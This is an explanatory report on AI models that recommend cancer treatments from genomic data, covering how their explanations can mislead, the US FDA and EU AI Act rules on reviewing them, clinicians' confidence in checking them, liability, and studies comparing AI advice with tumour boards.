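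The thirteenth patient's tumour contained three distinct populations of cancer cells. When the team simulated each population separately, they found targets that had not appeared in the simulation of the whole tumour. A sample taken after treatment contained a fourth population, with two changes linked to resistance in the model. A doctor could check every step of the first simulation and still not notice its error, which was to treat the tumour as one kind of cell.

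The map also leaves out immune cells. Its two final nodes describe the tumour, so the doctor has to consider side effects separately. In Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026), whose headline names the wrong disease, Fisher says clinicians may reject a suggested drug as too toxic, or may gain an option they would not otherwise have considered.

Other groups are building similar models from different data. *Precision Therapeutics in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2026) describes 41 networks, one per patient, fitted to gene activity. Another model uses MRI scans to simulate how breast tumours respond to chemotherapy. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* calls that model an important proof of concept, but says it does not establish that such simulations can predict acquired resistance or responses across targeted drugs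 and immunotherapies.

### Networks wired along known pathways

Drawing 379 arrows by hand takes a long time, and the papers rarely report how strong each one should be. Some developers therefore take the arrows from biology databases and use a computer to learn their strengths.

They start from a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds them up. In an ordinary network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so no unit has an obvious meaning. In a pathway-wired network, each unit (or small group of units) stands for a named process, and it receives input only from the genes and smaller processes that belong to it. The state h of a process p is

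h(p) = g( Σ w(p, j) × h(j) ), summed over the members j of p

where w(p, j) is the learned weight of member j and g is a fixed function that lets the response level off. If *BRCA1* belongs to "DNA repair" and not to "cell division", it can affect the first unit directly but not the second.

DrugCell, which Kuenzi, Park and colleagues published in 2020, was an early system of this kind for cancer drugs. They trained it on the responses of 1,235 cancer cell lines to 684 drugs. For each prediction, a user can see which processes influenced the result most. The researchers checked some of these explanations by experiment, using the processes to choose drug combinations and testing the combinations in cells and in mice carrying human tumours. However, the training data came from cells in dishes and have all the drawbacks of such screens.

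P-NET, by Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), used the genomes of 1,013 prostate cancers. It distinguished primary tumours from advanced, treatment-resistant ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen advanced tumour above a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. P-NET also highlighted the gene *MDM4*, which the researchers then linked to drug resistance in laboratory experiments. But a doctor cannot choose a treatment from the model's prediction, because it predicts how advanced a cancer is.

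*A deep learning model of tumor cell architecture elucidates response and resistance to CDK4/6 inhibitors* (Park, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model that predicts the response to a single drug, palbociclib, which doctors often combine with hormone treatment for cancers like the example patient's. The model grouped alterations in 90 genes into eight sets of proteins that work together. Its predictions carried over from cell lines to patients, while single-gene markers did not. The researchers disabled genes in the laboratory and confirmed that most of the sets affected the response to the drug. An oncologist could at least see whether the patient's mutations fall into one of the confirmed sets.

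Familiar names on the units can make an explanation seem more reliable than it is, though. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023), Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET repeatedly, changing only the random starting numbers. The units that appeared most important varied from run to run. Some also scored highly partly because of their position in the wiring, and the databases list more connections for heavily studied genes. A doctor who reads that "DNA repair" drove a prediction should therefore ask whether it still does when the developer retrains the model.

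### Predictors that learn from profiles and outcomes

The repair fault in the *BRCA1* example, called homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), makes tumours vulnerable to platinum chemotherapy and to PARP inhibitors such as olaparib. A search for *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* mutations misses some of these tumours. The ASCO Post's *WGS-Based Classifier Better Predicts HRD Across Cancer Types* reports that 24% of the HRD cases identified by a whole-genome classifier had neither mutation. The fault leaves a pattern of damage across the genome, and Technology Networks' *Genetic "Scars" in Cancer DNA Mapped* describes a British study that found it in 16% of breast tumours and 14% of ovarian tumours.

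Several research groups have trained software to recognise the pattern. Abbasi and Alexandrov used 1,043 breast and 182 ovarian cancers in *HRProfiler Detects Homologous Recombination Deficiency in Breast and Ovarian Cancers*. The newest system, HRD-Fuse from the National University of Singapore, appeared in *Nature Genetics* on 30 November 2026. Its developers analysed 3,164 whole genomes, according to Business News This Week. HRD-Fuse combines four types of change: small mutations, short insertions and deletions, large rearrangements, and gains or losses of stretches of DNA.

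UA.News' *Singapore develops AI to detect hidden DNA defects in tumors* reports that HRD-Fuse shows which types of damage influenced the result for each tumour. A clinician can compare these with the sequencing report, and if the prediction depends mainly on large rearrangements but the report lists hardly any, something has gone wrong. This check is coarser than in the UCL model because it doesn't connect the damage to the drug. It also can't show whether the tumour has since regained the ability to repair its DNA, because old damage stays in the genome. This may be one reason current clinical tests for HRD don't reliably guide the use of platinum or PARP inhibitors in high-grade ovarian cancer, a limitation that *DNA repair phenotypes inform carboplatin and PARP inhibitor response* notes.

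The developers also adapted HRD-Fuse to predict response to platinum chemotherapy, and it reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with less than 0.34 for existing predictors. The F1 score combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of responders the model correctly identifies, FP the number of non-responders it wrongly labels as responders, and FN the number of responders it misses. With 79 correct identifications and 42 errors, F1 is 158 / 200 = 0.79, however the errors are divided between FP and FN. That division matters a great deal to patients, because a missed responder may not get a drug that would have worked, while a false positive exposes someone to a toxic drug without benefit.

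F1 also depends on how many patients respond. If 65% of patients respond, labelling every patient a responder gives an F1 of 0.79. If 20% respond, it gives 0.33. A tool that finds only one in five responders but raises no false alarms also scores 0.33. News reports that call HRD-Fuse more than twice as accurate as its competitors are comparing F1 scores, not the share of patients each tool classifies correctly. To judge the result, a clinician needs to know the response rate, how many responders the tool missed and how many false alarms it raised. The code and trained model are public, so other hospitals can calculate these figures for their own patients. The developers also plan to test HRD-Fuse on new patients with local doctors.

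PERCEPTION, by Sinha, Vegesna and colleagues (2024), addresses the problem that made the UCL model fail in its thirteenth patient. It uses the RNA of individual tumour cells to predict how each cell population will respond to a drug. It bases the patient's prediction on the population predicted to be most resistant, because those cells can survive and regrow. The researchers trained it on drug screens of cell lines, then tested it on data from patients with myeloma (a blood cancer), breast cancer and lung cancer, where it did better than earlier predictors.

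A clinician can see which cell population PERCEPTION predicts will survive and, if a later biopsy is possible, check whether it did. It is harder to explain why PERCEPTION makes that prediction, because it depends on the activity of many genes at once. PERCEPTION also requires RNA data from single cells, which a whole genomic profile does not contain.

A model that predicts treatment response well at one hospital may do worse at another. *Exploring personalized neoadjuvant therapy selection strategies in breast cancer* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses MRI scans, medical reports and clinical data, including inherited mutations, to predict whether treatment before surgery will clear the cancer. The team trained it on 655 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then tested it on another 655 there and 241 at Duke University in the United States. For triple-negative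 cancer, the AUC was 0.75 at the Dutch institute but only 0.558 at Duke, hardly better than guessing. For hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer, it was about 0.85 at both.

The Duke data did not include medical reports, which may explain part of the drop. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 0.75. Han and colleagues provide heatmaps showing which areas of each scan influenced the prediction. A heatmap can correctly highlight the tumour even when the prediction for that patient is little better than chance.

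### Models that learn from raw DNA

Genomic foundation models learn from DNA sequences without any information about treatment. Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues at the Arc Institute and elsewhere released in 2025, trained on about 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Its task was to predict the next base from those before it. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so sequences that the model finds unlikely are more often damaging. Users can score a variant by subtracting two logarithms:

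score = log P(sequence with the variant) − log P(reference sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the variant disrupts something important. A small classifier trained on Evo 2's internal values separated harmful from harmless *BRCA1* variants with more than 90% accuracy. Such a classifier could help laboratories interpret variants of unknown significance, and they can check its predictions by measuring what the variants do in cells.

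However, the score doesn't show which drug to give. The example patient's *PIK3CA* mutation makes a protein overactive, while her *PTEN* mutation disables one. Evo 2 may rate both changes as unlikely, because evolution disfavours both, but drugs can target the first, and the second might make such a drug less effective. A developer would have to add a second model that links variants to treatment, and would then face the same shortage of patients as other developers.

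Evo 2 has billions of learned weights, and reading them one by one would be hopeless. At each position in the DNA, the model holds a long list of numbers, each of which takes part in many different patterns. The researchers trained a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list x as a sum of a few simpler parts:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

The d's are fixed directions called features, and the a's measure how strongly each is present. Training forces nearly all the a's to be zero at any one position. The researchers then looked at where each feature was active and found some at the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others where a protein folds into a particular shape.

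The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model can give a clinician something to check. If a variant switches off the feature for a coding boundary, the cell may be cutting the gene's RNA in the wrong place, and an RNA test can show whether it is. But many features have no clear meaning, and a different training run may produce different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained large autoencoders on a language model from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. A feature that matches known biology can still be useful, but failing to find a feature doesn't prove that the model ignores the biology it would represent.

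### How software divides the credit among genes

For most learned models, clinicians get a simpler kind of explanation, a list of genes with a score for each. Many of these lists use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The score for gene i is

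φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of genes, v(S) is the model's output when it can use only the genes in the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out gene i. The result is the average change in the output when gene i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the genes one at a time.

Take two genes, A and B, that are always active together. The output is 0 with neither gene, and 10 with A alone, B alone or both. If the software reveals A first, the output rises from 0 to 10 and A gets 10. If it reveals B first, the output is already 10 when A appears, so A gets 0. The average is

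φ(A) = ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 5

and B also gets 5. Now suppose that only A helps the tumour resist the drug, and that B is active because the same switch turns on both. The scores are still 5 and 5. A doctor who reads them as biology would think that blocking B might do some good, when it would do nothing.

With larger groups of co-expressed genes, the ranking can be misleading. If any one of ten such genes is enough to add the full 10 points, each gets a score of 1. An unrelated gene that adds 2 points then ranks above all ten, even though the group adds five times as much.

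The scores also depend on how the software hides a gene, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Suppose the model uses only gene B. One method estimates hidden values from the visible ones. Since B can be inferred from A, each gene gets 5. Another method fills in hidden values from other patients at random, which gives A 0 and B 10. The second result correctly describes the model, but it would lead a doctor to the wrong gene if A is the one that causes resistance.

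Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible set of genes. Twenty genes form about a million sets, and a genome has around 20,000 genes, so software usually takes shortcuts, such as sampling only some of the orders in which genes can be added. With sampling, two runs on the same patient can give slightly different scores.

### Tests of explanations

Researchers can test stability by training a model again and checking whether the same genes rank highest. Janizek, Dincer and colleagues did this for drug response in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug responses via ensembles of explainable machine-learning models* (2023), using artificial datasets in which they knew which genes determined the response. When genes were highly correlated, as they are in real tumours, the explanations identified the true genes less reliably, and models with similar accuracy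 could give different lists of genes. Averaging the importance scores over many models helped. The team then applied this method to laboratory tests of 133 drug combinations on leukaemia samples from 285 patients, and found a pattern related to how mature the leukaemia cells were.

A stable explanation may still not be faithful to what the model actually computes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, describes a test that replaces an image model's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. A faithful heatmap should then change completely, but some methods produced almost the same heatmap as before because they were mostly tracing the edges in the image. Grad-CAM, the method Han and colleagues used for their MRI scans, passed the test. Passing means only that the heatmap depends on the model, and the model can still be wrong about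 the patient.

Testing whether an explanation is true of the tumour requires changing the gene and observing the effect, as Park, Silva and colleagues did by disabling genes in cell lines. Few doctors could order such an experiment for one patient in the days before treatment starts, but they can ask whether the developer retrained the model and whether a laboratory has confirmed the top-ranked genes. Researchers have run separate experiments on how explanations affect doctors' decisions.

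### Should doctors use a model they can't read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read from the start. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that no simple explanation of a complicated model can be right in every case, because an explanation that always matched the model would have to reproduce all of it. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, since simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful.

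*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best example for her side. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One readable model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done better because doctors considered them high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home could have killed some of them. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same rule, and others like it, without anyone noticing.

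Testing the neural network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the patients with asthma there had also received the extra care. Confounding by indication can mislead a treatment model trained on cancer records in the same way.

The philosopher Alex John London disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also been misled by plausible explanations. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often precede sudden death. Doctors could inspect every step of this reasoning, but in a large randomised trial, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.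 On this view, a readable model may be more dangerous than an opaque one, because a plausible explanation makes people less inclined to ask for proof.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argue that current explanation methods can't show whether a particular decision is right, and that thorough testing protects patients better. Rejecting opaque models could also harm patients. If HRD-Fuse does find responders whom other tests miss, a hospital that rejects it because it is hard to interpret would deny those patients a drug that works.

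The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a trial that randomly assigned some patients to follow the model's advice would have exposed either the asthma error or the heartbeat error. The argument for opaque models is therefore strong where such trials exist, and accuracy on old records is a poor substitute. Such evidence is rare. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, no prospective trial has yet shown that an AI system that reads microscope slides of this cancer helps patients.

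It is also unclear how much accuracy doctors would lose by insisting on readable models. The UCL model's results give an F1 score of 20 / 28, or about 0.71, for predicting a complete response, close to HRD-Fuse's 0.79. These scores don't show which design predicts better, because they come from different patients, drugs and definitions of response. Researchers would have to run both models on the same tumours to compare them fairly.

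For common decisions, such as whether to give platinum chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, there are enough patients for a trial, and a model that passes one doesn't need to be readable. But few people resemble the patient with both *PIK3CA* and *PTEN* mutations, so a model's recommendation for her is hard to test this way. Building known biology into the model has an advantage here. The review *Integrative Computational Approaches to Prostate Cancer with Conditional Reprogramming* argues that it rules out impossible predictions, which helps a model generalise from limited patient data. Her oncologist could also look up the arrow from *PTEN* to the growth pathway and read the experiments behind it. If those experiments disagree, as the ESMO experts did about *PTEN*, the oncologist will at least know that the recommendation rests on an open question.

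## What the law expects clinicians to review, and whether they feel able to

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA does not regulate the software as a device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. Software that reads whole genomes fails one of those three, so it doesn't qualify even if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

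### The four US criteria

To stay outside device regulation, the software must be intended to meet all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
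4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in legally non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026. Earlier that month, it published a major revision without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual. The revision still kept many of the agency's existing policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

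For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers do the following:

- State what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. Software for urgent decisions fails, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.
- Name the input data and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they need to be.
- Describe how they built and tested the algorithm, with enough about the data and study results for doctors to judge whether it suits their own patients.
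- Show, with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in the information a program gives the doctor. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and a note of which studies best match the patient. The depression program provides neither the full reports nor the matching studies, so it is a device.

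Another example is a program that learned from 100,000 mammography cases at 10 sites. It fails FDA's test partly because doctors cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation. A developer might add a Shapley value for each variable, which could satisfy FDA. But these scores can give weight to a gene that has no effect on the tumour, so the doctor might be no better at spotting a mistake.

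The fourth criterion also concerns what developers provide and hardly addresses what doctors do with it. FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch.

### Why software that reads a genome is a device

The first criterion excludes software that analyses a pattern, which FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, for example, while a single blood glucose result is medical information. FDA also counts genetic sequences as patterns, along with the files that list a patient's variants, even after a laboratory has filtered them for links to disease. Software that interprets what those variants mean for the patient is therefore a device, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its output.

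In one of FDA's examples, a program takes a file of variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs, which is almost exactly the kind of system at issue here. FDA classes it as a device. In another example, a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, and the program lists the approved drugs for use with that test. FDA does not class this program as a device, provided it also meets the fourth criterion.

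The doctor in the *EGFR* example starts with one result from a test that FDA has reviewed, and can compare the list with the drugs' labels in a few minutes. The program that reads the variant file also identifies which of the patient's variants matter, and that step is much harder to check. The line can still look arbitrary, because both programs might name the same drug for the same mutation.

The example patient's case could fall on either side. If her oncologist entered a *PIK3CA* result from an authorised test, the program would resemble the *EGFR* example. If the oncologist entered both mutations from a whole-genome report, the answer would be less clear. FDA generally accepts a test result as medical information when the doctor uses the test as its FDA-required labelling describes, but many laboratories' sequencing tests have no such labelling.

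FDA also says it will not enforce device rules against some programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. This policy does not cover programs that use genomic data whose relevance to the recommendation has not been established.

For whole-genome systems, then, regulators can ask for evidence that the device works, and the doctor's review is an additional safeguard. They ask for more evidence when the device is riskier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025), low-risk devices usually need no FDA clearance before sale, moderate-risk devices generally need it, and high-risk devices generally need premarket approval, the most rigorous form of review.

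Language models are hard to test in the usual way because they accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same question. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not commit it to any approach. One idea is to test these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Developers would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. This could range from a test on old patient records to a randomised trial, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

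Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would be slow to reveal mistakes in cancer treatment, because outcomes take months or years to appear and few patients share any particular combination of mutations.

Federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects clinical care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

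### The test that supplies the genome

A treatment system also depends on the sequencing data it receives, and federal oversight of that data is weaker. Many laboratories design and run their own tests instead of buying kits. FDA long claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them as devices and expected the rule to affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories.

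A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. The judge held that a device is a physical product, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service, like a radiologist's reading of an X-ray (Papagiannopoulos, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). The government did not appeal. In September 2025, FDA removed the words that the rule had added to its regulations (Gonzalez, 2025, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*).

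Laboratories still need certification under a separate law, CLIA, which covers staff qualifications, quality control and regular proficiency testing. But as Papagiannopoulos points out, CLIA does not cover clinical validity, meaning how accurately a test identifies or predicts a patient's condition. A laboratory could therefore measure a tumour's pattern of DNA damage reliably without any federal regulator having checked that the pattern predicts the patient's response to platinum.

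Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for software. According to an article in the National Law Review, the judge's opinion implies that if only physical products are devices, perhaps software can't be one. But Hogan Lovells argues in *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* that software generating individual recommendations can fall under FDA oversight even if the test behind it does not.

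Hogan Lovells' reading seems stronger for software that a company sells separately, because Congress would have had little reason to exempt some software from the definition of a device if no software could be a device. The legal position is less clear when a laboratory runs the software itself and sends the doctor only a report, because the laboratory could call the interpretation part of its service. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

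### What European law will require

The example patient's hospital is in Amsterdam, so the European Union's AI Act applies. Developers of high-risk systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and also design their systems so that people can oversee them. Software is not exempt from the act just because a doctor can check it.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that buys a whole-genome system will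 therefore need someone who can judge its recommendations, and having an oncologist sign off on them may not be enough.

AI medical devices are high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, which it does for the vast majority, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed their start dates without changing their wording.

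| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices and diagnostic tests | 2 August 2028 |

A treatment-recommendation system that counts as a medical device has until August 2028 to comply. If it is on the market by then, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

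The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some of them, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. This power does not cover hospitals' duties under Article 26. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal to move medical devices to a part of the act where the high-risk requirements do not apply by default.

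Patients gain few rights of their own under the EU AI Act. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for uses listed in Annex III, so it would not cover a recommendation from a medical device.

### Do clinicians feel able to check?

American and European law both assume that clinicians can understand the information developers give them, but many clinicians doubt that they can. Gray, Hicks-Courant and colleagues (2014), in *Physicians' Attitudes About Multiplex Tumor Genomic Testing*, surveyed doctors at a major US cancer centre before it introduced broad tumour testing. Of the 160 who took part (a response rate of 61%), 22% reported low confidence in their genomic knowledge. Most participants also led research, so doctors at ordinary hospitals may well have felt less confident.

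Doctors outside cancer care seemed much less prepared to use genetics in choosing drugs and doses. In *Adoption of Pharmacogenomic Testing by US Physicians* (2012), Stanek, Sanders and colleagues found that only 10.3% of the 10,303 doctors who replied to their survey felt adequately informed about such tests. Those replies came from only about 3% of the nearly 400,000 doctors contacted. Both surveys are also more than ten years old, and younger doctors have had more training in genomics.

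*Interactive or static reports to guide clinical interpretation of cancer genomics* (Gray, Gagan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well doctors understood genomic reports. The researchers recruited 105 doctors at a cancer centre, 29% of those they invited. Of these, 34% said they had difficulty making treatment recommendations from the standard report. The doctors then read reports on three hypothetical patients and answered questions worth 18 points. Those given the standard report scored 10.5 on average, and those given an interactive version with built-in explanations scored 11.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

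Doctors who used the interactive report were better at judging sequencing quality and at noticing when a result needed caution, for example because the sample contained few tumour cells. They were also clearly more satisfied, although the evidence that they understood more overall was weak. A developer that measured only satisfaction might overestimate how well its explanations worked.

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Care* (2024), Hantel, Walsh and colleagues surveyed 387 US oncologists, of whom 204 (52.7%) replied. Of those who replied, 84.8% said that oncologists must be able to explain an AI model before using it in the clinic. Most (76.5%) also thought oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% felt confident that they could recognise a model trained on unrepresentative data. Yet the FDA wants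 developers to describe their data so that doctors can make this judgement.

The oncologists who did not reply could change these figures a lot. If none of them thought a model must be explainable, 45% of all 387 oncologists would hold that view, and if all of them did, 92% would. Interest in AI may have affected who replied, and the researchers can't tell in which direction.

Interviews give a better idea of what doctors mean by an explanation. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient a model had used, so that they could tell when it was missing something they knew. For the breast cancer patient, such an explanation would show the oncologist whether the system had taken her diabetes into account.

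Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists for *"Hello AI"*, a study of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and weaknesses and what its designers had optimised it to do, much as they would want to know a colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion. Neither group was choosing drugs from genomic profiles, so oncologists may have other needs. But a developer could provide most of the information the two groups wanted, even for a model that nobody can interpret.

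Surveys and interviews can't show how well clinicians review recommendations. A confident oncologist may overlook a mistake that a less confident one might find by looking up the trial. Clinicians may also want explanations that don't help them. Researchers can measure whether explanations help only by giving clinicians wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept.

### Who is liable when the treatment harms the patient?

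Hantel and colleagues also asked oncologists who should be responsible for legal problems arising from AI. Most often they chose developers (90.7%), and 47.1% thought doctors shared the responsibility. In an American court, however, a patient would often start with a claim against the doctor.

A doctor generally commits malpractice when care below the professional standard injures a patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to AI, and its analysis suggests the following outcomes when a patient is harmed.

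| AI recommends | Doctor's decision | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No |
| Standard care | Overrides it and gives non-standard care | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Follows it | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Overrides it and gives standard care | No |

On this analysis, the doctor's safest course is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. That discourages doctors from following a whole-genome system in the cases where it could help most, such as a patient whose combination of mutations no guideline covers. It also means a doctor who wrongly rejects good but unusual advice faces little legal risk. The standard of care may change as more doctors use AI, and for some rare cancers the standard may be unclear.

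Jurors may see things differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults descriptions of a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They showed no similar preference for doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury, so the study is only a rough guide to what would happen in court.

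Courts have decided few cases about liability for health care AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) relies largely on cases about older kinds of software. It is also unclear who is liable when an algorithm changes after a hospital has bought it (ArentFox Schiff, *Beyond the Algorithm*).

A patient might sue the developer instead, but FDA's decisions can affect that claim. If software stays outside device regulation because doctors can review its recommendations, the developer can argue that the doctor had everything needed to spot the mistake. If a device has gone through full premarket approval, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. Most AI devices reach the market through less demanding routes, which protect manufacturers less.

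European patients will find it easier to sue developers under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a patient can show that a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect unless the developer rebuts it. The directive covers claims against manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain. National law still decides whether a doctor was negligent in following or overriding the AI.

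## Studies comparing AI recommendations with those of expert boards

Most tests of AI treatment advice use a molecular tumour board's recommendations as the standard. Researchers give the AI system part of what a board would know about past or fictional patients, then measure concordance, the share of cases in which the system and the board recommend the same treatment. These studies are quick, and they put no patient at risk because no doctor acts on the AI's advice.

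Hospitals have a practical reason to want the results, because expert boards take a lot of time. Boards at Japan's leading cancer genomics hospitals spend about 35 hours preparing for each meeting, usually held weekly, according to Bando, Naito and colleagues (2024) in *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software*.

Researchers might give the system the breast cancer patient's diagnosis, earlier treatments and two mutations. If the board had chosen the *PIK3CA* drug, the researchers would record a match if the system recommended it too and an error if it recommended capivasertib, even if capivasertib was the better drug for her.

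### How often do boards agree with one another?

A board's recommendations are an unreliable standard for judging an AI's because another board might have recommended something else. In Japan, representatives of 12 leading hospitals agreed on model answers for 50 simulated patients, and the hospitals' boards then made their own recommendations without seeing those answers. Bando and colleagues report that the boards matched the model answers 62% of the time on average, with individual hospitals ranging from 48% to 86%. The boards matched 88% to 100% of the time for alterations with strong evidence behind a treatment, but only 18% to 30% of the time when the evidence was weak. Some boards also gave different recommendations for patients with similar test results.

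Experts also disagree about how good a board's advice is. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked two specialists to score the recommendations that the Augsburg board and ChatGPT had made for the same 20 patients. The correlation between the two specialists' scores was 0.80 for ChatGPT's recommendations but only 0.26 for the board's.

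If the board is sometimes wrong, measuring concordance with the board can make a better adviser look worse. Suppose each patient has two treatment options, one of which is right. The board picks the right one 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to be wrong when the board is right as when it is wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Board right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
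| Board wrong | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |

The AI and the board agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 72% + 2% = 74% of cases. A study that treated the board as always correct would therefore estimate the AI's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%. In the 26% of cases where the two disagree, the AI is right more than twice as often as the board.

An AI that shares the board's mistakes would agree with the board far more often. Suppose the board is right in 80% of cases, and the AI makes all the same mistakes and is also wrong in another 6% of cases. The AI is then right in only 74% of cases but agrees with the board in 94%. Training a system to imitate past board decisions could produce this pattern.

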